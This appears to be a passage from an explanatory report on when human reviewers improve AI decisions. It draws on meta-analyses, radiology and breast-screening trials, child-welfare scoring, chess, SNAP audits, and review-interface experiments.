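In October 2026, the same team published an update limited to generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on 420 papers and again found that people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). Almost none of the studies were in the first analysis, so this is close to an independent replication. The second estimate comes from only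 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. It shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers, but is still negative.

Explanations made no significant difference in the first analysis, but in the second, people gained more from AI that gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such patterns as hypotheses to test, because the experiments with explanations may also have differed in other ways.

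Results vary enormously between experiments, so a particular hospital or benefits office can't use these averages to predict its own results. Experiments may also understate what reviewers contribute. If a researcher gives the person and the AI the same image, the person can't use what a doctor would learn from meeting the patient.

### Four kinds of case

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In one task, people identified birds in pictures. They were right 81 percent of the time alone, the AI was right 73 percent of the time alone, and people with the AI were right 90 percent of the time. In another, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right only 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so a hotel site would have gotten more accurate results from the AI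 alone.

When the person and the AI each judge a case alone, both are right, only one is right, or neither is. The table estimates how common each situation was, assuming the person's errors were independent of the AI's.

| Who is right alone | Birds | Hotel reviews | What the person should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 59% | 40% | Accept |
| Only the AI | 14% | 33% | Accept |
| Only the person | 22% | 15% | Override |
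| Neither | 5% | 12% | Look for more evidence |

A person who always knew which row a case belonged to could have reached 95 percent accuracy on the birds and 88 percent on the hotel reviews. On these assumptions, people working with the AI correctly resolved about 86 percent of their disagreements with it on the birds, but only about 60 percent on the hotel reviews. Siding with the AI every time would have correctly resolved 69 percent of the hotel disagreements.

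The relative accuracy of the AI and the reviewer determines which of the middle rows is larger. When the AI is much more accurate, the reviewer is wrong in most disagreements, so a reviewer who can't tell which disagreements are their own mistakes should accept the AI's decision.

How much a reviewer can improve the results depends on how many of the AI's errors the reviewer would also make. If the reviewer is right only where the AI is also right, no override can help. A reviewer who is more accurate than the AI overall must be right in some cases where it is wrong, but a less accurate reviewer may not be.

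Even when the person and the AI make different errors, the person still has to recognise when to override the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That seems plausible for the hotel reviews, where people's 55 percent accuracy was barely better than chance. Many of their right answers must have been lucky guesses, so they would have had little sense of which answers to trust.

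Some evidence from medicine suggests that the errors of doctors and language models differ enough to be useful. analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on an international study, led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, in which combinations of doctors and AI models gave the most accurate open-ended diagnoses. But pooling several answers, as a collective does, is a different task from correcting one. A group of doctors and models can have the knowledge needed for a better diagnosis even when an individual doctor fails to draw on it, as seems to have happened in the 2024 trial of doctors with access to GPT-4.

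Nina Kottler, chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, says in Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* that it is possible but "not necessarily easy" to get a radiologist to accept the AI every time it is right and dismiss it every time it is wrong.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists diagnose chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image and sometimes also saw the AI's estimated probability of each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers counted a disease as present if five experienced chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50 percent.

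The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78 percent of the radiologists did. Its estimates also moved the radiologists' own estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's. But on average the radiologists were no more accurate with the AI than without it, because they improved when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and got worse when it was unsure.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, the radiologists gave their own evidence 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26. Underweighting good advice wastes some of its value, but it can't by itself make a decision worse, because the person still moves in the right direction, just not far enough.

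The harm came from a second mistake. Radiologists treated the AI's report as new evidence, although the AI was looking at the same X-ray and much of what it reported was evidence they had already used. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect a disease, and the AI gives the disease a 40 percent probability because of the same shadow. The radiologist may become more suspicious, although the AI has added no new evidence. In the experiment, radiologists raised their estimates on average when the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent.

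Combining the two sources correctly would have been slightly more accurate than using the AI alone. On a common measure of diagnostic accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the AI scored 0.85 and the best combination would have scored 0.88.

The AI was an academic image classifier from 2019, and newer systems may be better at indicating how uncertain their outputs are. The specialists' shared opinion, which was used as the right answer, could also be wrong, but the finding held under several other definitions of the right answer. The finding was an average, and 48 percent of the radiologists did improve with the AI.

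The AI did not make the radiologists more accurate, but the clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their average deviation from the specialists' verdict by 4 percent. For example, an opaque patch on the lung is more likely to be pus from pneumonia if the patient has a cough, and more likely to be cancer if not.

### Child-welfare staff who overrode faulty scores

The best field evidence for keeping a person involved in decisions comes from a software fault in a child welfare tool. In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the tool, which gives each report of child abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20. Hotline staff see the score and decide whether to send someone to investigate. For more than a year, the tool read some of its inputs incorrectly, often as zero, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

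De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores correctly and compared them with the staff's decisions. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff sent almost 60 percent for investigation if the recalculated score was higher, and around 30 percent otherwise. The investigators' findings supported these choices. More than half of the families they visited whose displayed score had been too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range.

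Staff decisions followed the scores more closely after the tool was introduced than before, so staff had not simply ignored it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that staff still heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct data. Staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so people hired later might not do as well.

Staff were less good at resisting scores that were too high. The highest scores triggered a flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report without an investigation. They investigated 66 percent of all flagged reports and 57 percent of those flagged only because of the fault, so they overrode 43 percent of the faulty flags and a little under 34 percent of the sound ones. Assuming the recalculated flags were correct, overriding at those rates would have raised accuracy only if at least roughly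 40 percent of all flags had been faulty.

That standard is unfair to the staff, though, because they were never supposed to decide based on the score alone. A worker might close a high-scoring report because the caller described nothing harmful or because someone had recently investigated the family. The study also can't show whether staff noticed that a score looked wrong or just gave more weight to what the caller told them, though either would protect a child from a faulty score.

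The study shows that people with their own source of information can compensate for errors in a model's inputs. It is weaker evidence that they can correct a model that produces a wrong result from correct inputs, because De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have calculated. The hotel reviewers and the radiologists had a task closer to this second, harder one.

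### How chess players lost their advantage

Chess shows how a person's contribution can change as the machine improves. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which a player consults a chess program (an engine) during the game. From 2005 to 2008, "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mixture of people and engines. The mixed teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best humans and the best machines of the time, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024).

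The evidence that freestyle chess teams, in which people play with computer help, outperform computers alone is more mixed than popular accounts suggest. University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later chess engine to evaluate 850 performances from freestyle tournaments and a similar number by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places in a ranking by how often moves matched the engine's choices, but their errors were slightly larger on average than the computers'. Some of the best computer results came from matches with more thinking time, so the comparison may be slightly unfair to the teams.

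Engines then became much stronger. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, cite research on tournaments in which ordinary chess skill predicted success less well once players had strong engines, while skill in selecting and tuning the engines began to matter. They describe a person who overrides a far stronger machine as an "asymmetric error channel", with few chances to improve a move and many to spoil it. The last row of the benefits table shows the same imbalance, with 4 decisions fixed and 29 spoiled.

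Giving the person a higher-level role did not permanently protect them from being replaced either. In centaur chess, the person's main job was often to choose between engines when they disagreed. A program now does this, according to Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024).

Some players think people are still useful alongside chess engines. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says that in correspondence games, where players have days to make each move, people and engines still research openings together. In the forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess?*, a former high-ranking player describes comparing several engines and exploiting their known weaknesses, but concedes that this takes a lot of time. Neither source measures how much the person adds.

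*Modeling the Centaur* gives one reason the benefit is hard to obtain. Its experiments paired a strong engine with a program that imitates human moves. The weaker partner had some relative advantages, but an expert could identify only a small fraction of them.

Chess is an unusually bad case for the human reviewer because the engine has all the relevant information, which is on the board. A benefits officer can phone the claimant and may learn something that the AI wasn't given. How long that advantage lasts depends on what information the office gives its AI, as well as on how capable the AI becomes.

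### When some errors are much worse than others

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad. A reviewer who lowers it can still be worth having if the errors she fixes are worse than the ones she introduces:

average harm of a fixed error / average harm of a spoiled decision > number spoiled / number fixed

The benefits reviewer introduces 28 errors and fixes 20, so her review reduces total harm if the errors she fixes are on average more than 1.4 times as harmful as the ones she introduces. With the AI that makes only 10 errors per 1,000 decisions, they would have to be more than 7 times as harmful.

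Suppose one of the 20 errors she corrected would have caused a family to lose its home, at a cost of $20,000, and every other mistake costs $100. She then prevents $21,900 of harm and causes $2,800, but the office would have dismissed her if it had looked only at average accuracy.

A reviewer's corrections can also do more harm than good, for example if she fixes twenty small errors but turns one correct decision into a catastrophe. People are especially likely to miss rare kinds of error, and the worst errors are often rare.

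Agarwal and colleagues calculated how the division of work between radiologists and the AI in their experiment should depend on the seriousness of a missed disease. The typical radiologist acted as though a false alarm was half as bad as a missed disease. If a missed disease cost less than $100, the best policy left almost every case to the AI, because a radiologist's time cost about $10 per patient. If a missed disease cost enough, the best policy used radiologists in 51 percent of cases, mostly without the AI's estimate. Radiologists were more accurate than the AI when it was unsure, so their time was worth paying for in those cases.

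Experiments like those in the meta-analyses provide little evidence about whether reviewers prevent disasters. A reviewer who prevents one disaster in 10,000 cases raises average accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small a change for a study of a few hundred cases to detect. People can therefore defend any reviewer, however poor, by saying that she might prevent a disaster. An office can test that claim by seeding serious errors separately from minor ones, and by sorting the decisions she changed according to how much harm each mistake would have done.

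## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

Suppose a benefits office's AI makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 50 of them wrong. At 6 minutes per decision, reviewing them all would take 125 people working eight hours without a break. Three people could comfortably review 200 a day, or 2 percent. How the office picks those 200 determines which errors the reviewers can catch.

### What a random sample can reveal

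If the office picks the 200 at random, the chance that they include at least one error is:

chance = 1 − (1 − error rate)^(sample size) = 1 − 0.995^200 = 63 percent

If the reviewers catch only half of the errors they see, the chance that they find at least one drops to 39 percent. The sample contains one error on average, so even perfect reviewers would leave about 49 of the day's 50 errors uncorrected. Random sampling is therefore a very poor way to correct individual decisions.

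Reviewing a sample of decisions is a good way to measure the error rate, given enough time. In 30 days the office reviews 6,000 decisions, which contain about 30 errors. If the reviewers found them all, the office could estimate the error rate at 0.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.7 percent. This precision depends on how many decisions the office reviews and hardly at all on how many the AI makes, so an office with a million decisions a day could use a sample of the same size.

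Reviewers who catch half of the errors would report an error rate of 0.25 percent, so the office has to divide the reported rate by their catch rate to estimate the true one. Someone also has to confirm each objection. If the reviewers wrongly override 2.9 percent of correct decisions, as the benefits reviewer did in the earlier example, they will make about six mistaken objections a day and find one real error every two days.

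Random samples also reveal faults that affect many cases. If a software update raised the error rate to 5 percent, the reviewers would find about five errors a day instead of one every two days. An alarm set to go off at three confirmed errors in a day would go off on 88 percent of such days, and on only about 1 in 70 ordinary days. Rare, disastrous mistakes are much harder to find this way. If the AI makes one a day, these reviewers will take 100 days on average to find the first.

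To measure errors in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, state auditors reopen the files of randomly chosen households each month and interview the recipients again (Chohlas-Wood, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, 2026). The federal government uses the results to estimate each state's payment error rate, the money overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6 percent or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

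### The error rate below which checking does not pay

An office can also use random audits to decide whether a kind of decision needs checking at all. Lijo offers a model for this, based on the search theory that the mathematician Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. It treats checking as a search for something that may not be there, and uses five quantities:

- q is the share of the AI's drafts that contain an error.
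- V is the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking a draft.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once the reviewer finds it.
- c is the number of minutes an error costs later if it escapes, and is larger than R.

The chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is:

s(V) = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

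If κ is 5 minutes, 5 minutes of checking finds 63 percent of errors and 10 minutes finds 86 percent. Each extra minute finds less than the one before. The expected time per draft, including time lost later, is:

expected time = V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]

At the start of a check, each minute has a chance of about q/κ of turning up an error, and finding it saves c − R minutes. Checking therefore pays only if q × (c − R) / κ is greater than the one minute it costs. Rearranged, this gives the break-even error rate:

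q† = κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, but takes up 600 minutes if it escapes. The break-even error rate is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. If the AI is wrong less often than that, even the first minute of checking takes more time than it saves on average.

When the AI's error rate q is above the break-even rate q†, the best checking time is κ × ln(q/q†). That gives about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10 percent and 9 minutes at 5 percent. In both cases, 0.85 percent of drafts still go out with an error, because the reviewer checks less when the AI is better.

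A reviewer loses more time by underestimating the AI's error rate than by overestimating it. If the true rate is above 8.5 percent and she thinks it is a tenth as high, she saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the errors she lets through make the total loss 33.5 minutes. If she thinks the rate is ten times higher than it is, she loses only 7 minutes.

#### Why stopping takes about 350 clean audits

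The AI's error rate is unknown, so an office needs evidence before it stops checking. If the true rate were at the break-even point of 0.85 percent, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts were all correct would be (1 − 0.0085)^k, which is below 5 percent when k = 352. After 352 audits with no errors, the office can therefore be 95 percent confident that the rate is below the break-even point.

An AI that is good enough to go unchecked may still fail this test. In this example, one with a true error rate of 0.5 percent would pass only 17 percent of the time. The auditors also have to catch every error. If they catch only half, the office needs about 700 clean audits. The old audits become a poor guide to the AI's error rate when the AI is updated or the kind of cases it handles changes.

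#### What the model leaves out

Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer never raises a false alarm. Lijo also assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate, decides in advance how long to check, and cares about everyone's time as much as her own. The exact formulas fail with a different search curve, but a reviewer who trusts the AI too much still never checks more or lets fewer errors through.

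False alarms and the prevalence effect would both make checking less worthwhile than it is in the model. The estimate of the average time lost to an escaped error can also be badly wrong. If one escaped error in a thousand wastes an extra 600,000 minutes, the average doubles to 1,200 minutes and the break-even rate halves.

Lijo tested an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and has no data on people. The model checked nine figures in each of a set of business briefs. When 30 percent of the briefs contained an error and the prompt gave the true rate, no errors got through. When the prompt instead gave a rate of 3 percent, 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. But when the prompt gave true rates, the model checked either everything or nothing in 96 percent of cases, while the theory predicts a gradual change. People may behave differently from both the model and the theory.

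### Five ways to fill the queue

An error rate of 0.5 percent overall can hide a group of cases with a rate of 5 percent. An office should therefore apply the same reasoning to each kind of case:

value of a review = chance of an error × catch rate × harm prevented − cost of the review

Random selection ignores all of these differences. The other methods each estimate part of the formula.

**Stakes and reversibility.** An office can review every decision that would stop someone's benefits, and let the AI make small changes that are easy to undo. The office doesn't need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong, and a program can enforce the rule. The rule fails when nobody can see the stakes in advance. An address correction seems trivial, but a mistake in it can send a notice to the wrong house and cause the claimant to miss a deadline. A decision that can formally be reversed may also take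 years to reverse, as happened to some people in Michigan. If the AI rarely errs on high-stakes cases, the prevalence effect will make reviewers more likely to miss the errors it does make.

**The system's confidence.** Many AI systems attach a probability or a risk score to each decision, so an office can send only the uncertain ones to a person. Sending fewer decisions saves work but lets more errors through. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested several cutoffs on 2,652 mammography exams that an AI had scored from 1 to 10. If radiologists had skipped every exam with a score of 5 or less, they would have read 47 percent fewer exams but skipped 7 percent of those with cancer. A cutoff of 2 would have saved 17 percent of the work and skipped 1 percent of the cancers.

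In the benefits office, suppose that 30 of the day's 50 errors are among the AI's 200 least confident decisions. If reviewers checked those 200 and caught half the errors, they would correct 15 a day, 30 times as many as with a random sample. But even better reviewers would never see the 20 errors that the AI made confidently, so the office would not know about them.

Upgrading the AI doesn't necessarily fix this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 percent. For interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings after a normal result, the share stayed at about 45 percent. The upgrade helped only with cancers that radiologists were already finding, although some of the ones they missed may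 have been invisible at the time.

The same score can also mean something different when the system is used in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British sites, the data differed enough from the earlier test data that the cutoffs needed adjusting.

**Disagreement between systems.** An office can run two AI systems and review the cases where they disagree. Suppose each gets 5 percent of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 9.5 percent of cases, and these will include 95 percent of the first system's errors. If they share half of their errors, they will disagree on 5 percent of cases, and these will include only half of the first system's errors. An office that counts disagreements might mistake the lower count for an improvement.

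Disagreement between a person and an AI can also trigger a review. In the GEMINI study, a live test reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers took another look when the AI recommended recalling a woman for more tests and the radiologists did not. These extra reviews found additional cancers but increased the workload by 6 percent and recalls by 11.3 percent.

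**Learning when to defer.** A case that confuses the AI may also confuse the reviewer, and if it does, sending it to her achieves little. Developers can instead train a model on past cases to predict whether the reviewer or the AI is more likely to be right. Training requires the reviewer's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer for many cases. The predictions can go wrong when experienced reviewers leave or the workload grows, and the model can't learn from errors that nobody discovered.

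Even a simpler division of labour can help. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes a test on past mammograms in which an AI settled the clearly normal exams and radiologists read the rest with its help. Together they detected 89.8 percent of cancers, against 87.2 percent for the average radiologist alone and 84.6 percent for the AI alone. They were also better at recognising healthy women than either was alone.

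Confident errors can defeat all of these methods except random selection and, if the case happens to be important, selection by stakes. An office that uses a score should therefore reserve some of its reviews, perhaps 50 of the 200, for cases picked at random from those the score did not select. That gives 1,500 reviews in 30 days. If careful reviewers found no errors in them, the office could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 500 of the unselected decisions were wrong.

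### Who gets a second reader in breast screening

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women screened have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which exams needed a second reader. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported reading.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI gave each exam a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score. One radiologist read exams with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to display only after reading the exam themselves.

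Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with almost the same rate of false alarms. They did 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. This reduction follows almost directly from the rule, because reading 90 percent of exams once and the rest twice averages 1.1 readings per exam instead of 2.

The final results appeared in January 2026, after two years of follow-up. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the group screened without it had 93, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with the AI and 73.8 percent without it. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more with the AI. The researchers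 had decided beforehand to accept up to 20 percent more as "non-inferior", so the AI group passed narrowly.

This is the best evidence that an organisation can cut human review substantially without making results worse. It is less clear how much the selection contributed to the trial's results. The AI also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists had instructions to recall women with the very highest scores unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Those two measures probably account for many of the extra cancers found. The trial also used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and nearly all the radiologists had more than five years of experience.

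A Spanish trial went further and had nobody read the exams that the AI classified as low-risk. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that radiologists read only about a third of all exams. The cancer detection rate was 15.2 percent higher, but recalls rose by 14.8 percent and failed the trial's non-inferiority test, according to the abstract reproduced by the Institut national du cancer (2026). The detection rate counts only the cancers that screening finds, so it leaves out any in the unread exams, which would be found later, as interval cancers or at the next screening.

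| How the AI affects who reads an exam | Readers' workload | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI: the score determines one or two readers | −44% | +29% | +8%, possibly chance |
| Spanish trial: nobody reads low-risk exams | −64% | +15% | +15% |
| GEMINI, live: extra look when the AI disagrees | +6% | More | +11% |
| GEMINI, simulated: the AI replaces some second readers | −44% | One fewer | −6% |

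The percentages come from different countries and AI systems, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do suggest that, before picking a method, an organisation has to decide whether it wants to save work or catch more errors, although the method tested in MASAI did both.

An AI can also choose who gets a different kind of check. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial of women who had normal mammograms but AI scores in the top 6.9 percent. Researchers randomly assigned them to have an MRI scan or not. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower with MRI. An MRI scan provides evidence that a second reader of the same mammogram wouldn't have. But the trial didn't offer MRI to women with lower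 scores, so it can't show how many cancers the AI's selection missed.

### Reviewing food-assistance payments

The penalties for SNAP errors give American states a strong reason to check cases before they pay benefits. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways to do this, using records of past payment errors. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks the cases, and reviewers search chosen parts of the riskiest ones for errors, such as the earned income section. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies, such as a wage that does not match the pay stub. In combined review, staff check all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags.

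Of the 48 mainland states and Washington, D.C., 27 started at or above the 6 percent threshold. Combined review brought 26 of them below it, risk-based review 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where both combined and risk-based review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

The study did not use a real AI to flag errors, and its assumptions largely explain the cost advantage. It assumes that a reviewer takes 5 minutes to check a flag, that 80 percent of flags are real, and that she corrects 80 percent of the real errors, so she fixes 7.7 errors an hour. Searching one part of a file takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, so she could fix errors in only three parts an hour even if every part she searched contained one. Risk-based review still cost three times as much when Chohlas-Wood assumed a perfect list of the cases with errors. When he raised the success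 rate of ordinary searches from 50 to 80 percent, the cost ratio fell from about 7 to 2.8.

If an applicant never mentions a job, the documents may still be consistent, leaving the AI nothing to flag. In the simulation, reviewing only flagged cases quickly brought California below the threshold but never did so for Massachusetts. It was enough for between 14 and 27 of the 27 jurisdictions, depending on which kinds of error the AI could detect.

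Flags can also narrow what people look for. In the main version of combined review, staff checked the flag and did not search the rest of the file, which is one reason Washington, D.C., stayed above the threshold. A version in which staff also searched the rest of each flagged file succeeded in all 27 jurisdictions but usually cost more.

A state may not need a sophisticated model to start. Chohlas-Wood cites one state that projected it could reduce its error rate by about 25 percent by using three simple rules to choose cases to review. The state's experienced caseworkers took less than 5 minutes per case when they checked only income.

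### Approving plans and limits in advance

An agent's actions are harder to sort than benefit claims, because the risk of one action depends on the others. A user can approve the plan and set limits before the agent starts, instead of choosing which actions to review. The limits might specify which folders the agent can change, whom it can email and how much it can spend. A separate program enforces them, and the agent contacts the user only when it needs to exceed one.

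When people review a plan instead of each action, they judge something they can understand, which may be why users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single actions. The agent can also work at full speed within its limits.

An agent may depart from its plan when something unexpected happens, so the enforced limits matter more than the plan. These limits have to cover totals as well as single actions. If a benefits AI can change any payment by up to $200 without approval, it could move $2 million a day by making 10,000 decisions. Permissions that seem reasonable separately can also be harmful together. For example, an agent that can read customer files and send email can leak the files.

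An agent with tight limits must often ask for exceptions, and a user who tires of the requests may widen the limits until they no longer protect anything. Making more actions reversible can reduce the requests. If a program keeps deleted files for a month or holds outgoing payments until the evening, the agent can proceed without asking and a person can still undo a mistake.

### Handing a task over entirely

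New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation designed a limit of this kind in 2018. It receives about 2 million injury claims a year and accepts about 96 percent. It planned to let a computer accept simple claims immediately, using models built from 12 million past claims. The computer could not decline a claim, and passed any it did not accept to staff.

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) used this scheme to illustrate an argument about when people should stop supervising a system. They start from the premise that people become complacent about systems that are usually right, and they think expertise and training do little to prevent this. Supervision is therefore least dependable when a system is good but still makes errors that matter. A poor system keeps people alert, and a nearly perfect one makes so few errors that inattention does little harm.

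They conclude that an organisation should generally not hand a high-stakes decision to a system unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a skilled person. Once the system meets that standard, a person need not watch it. If it meets the standard for only parts of the decision, the organisation can hand over those parts and leave the rest for a person to decide themselves. A weaker system may still give useful advice if it draws on information the person lacks.

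The advice to give people real work instead of monitoring is sound and agrees with Bainbridge's. But the argument roughly equates "better than human" with "near perfect." If experts are wrong in 10 percent of cases and an AI is wrong in 5 percent, the AI is much better but still makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions. A reviewer might prevent enough of that harm to be worth keeping. The system can also do badly for a group of people even if its average is good.

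The New Zealand scheme avoids some of these problems because a wrong acceptance costs the corporation money but does not leave an injured person without treatment. It may also make the staff's work easier to do well, because the claims they should decline would be less rare. If the computer correctly accepted half of all claims, these would rise from about 4 to 8 percent of the claims staff read. People with unusual injuries would still wait longer than people with simple ones. The corporation would also need to audit a random sample of the computer's acceptances, since few claimants would complain about a mistake in their favour.

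## Helping reviewers judge for themselves

Once an organisation has chosen which cases a person reviews, it has to design what that person sees and does. A reviewer who reads the AI's answer first and finds nothing obviously wrong will usually agree with it. Most designs are therefore meant either to help reviewers form their own view before they see the answer or to make the answer easier to check.

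### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The simplest measure is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own. She then has no number or verdict to anchor on, and she notices when the AI disagrees with her. Radiologists in the Swedish screening trial had similar instructions for the AI's marks on a mammogram. Psychologists call such a step a cognitive forcing function, because it interrupts quick, intuitive judgement and makes the person think the case through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation. A hospital might, for example, require doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

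In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people recruited online. For each pictured meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. For comparison, some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

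| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the AI was right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen its advice. Forcing made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions, apparently because people also rejected more good suggestions. If the rates in the table held for other systems, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about one case in five. This threshold is rough because the 5-point loss on good suggestions could easily be larger or smaller. An office could still want forcing with a more accurate AI if accepting a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right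 one.

Mitchell and colleagues cite this experiment as initial evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The evidence is correlational. People who trusted a design less, or were less keen to use it, tended to do better when the AI was wrong. On average, people rated how much they wanted to use the system at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people who enjoy demanding mental work, who also gained the most from forcing. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way to choose a review screen.

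The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait. Results also vary by setting, and *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which forcing designs made automation bias worse.

The main drawback of answering first is the time it takes. A reviewer who needs 60 minutes to write an assessment and 15 to check one would save no time with the AI if she wrote her own version first. She could instead read the file and record a provisional verdict, such as "eligible", before opening the draft. When a judgement takes seconds, as with many images, answering first adds little time. It also gives the office a record of how accurate its reviewers are without the AI, which is otherwise hard to get.

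### Explanations that make checking easier

Many designers show the AI's reasons and expect reviewers to notice when the reasons are bad. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions. Each version had about 100 participants.

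Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews, people got 89 percent right with the confidence figure alone and 88 percent right when the AI also explained its answer. On the beer reviews and the law school questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The explanation seems to have made people more likely to accept the answer in both cases.

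On the book reviews, by contrast, people with explanations did about 5 percent better when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on that task and had learned to rely on it less. But reviewers who doubt an answer also need to be able to work out a better one. The researchers also tried showing people the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, but they did not get significantly more of them right.

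In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. If so, an explanation should help only if it makes checking easier. They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits and a simulated AI that picked the right one 80 percent of the time. Half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

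On small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate when the route was highlighted. Following a coloured line until it hits a wall is much easier than solving a maze of that size. When the researchers gave the same route in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong exits than with the highlights, because they had to trace the directions themselves.

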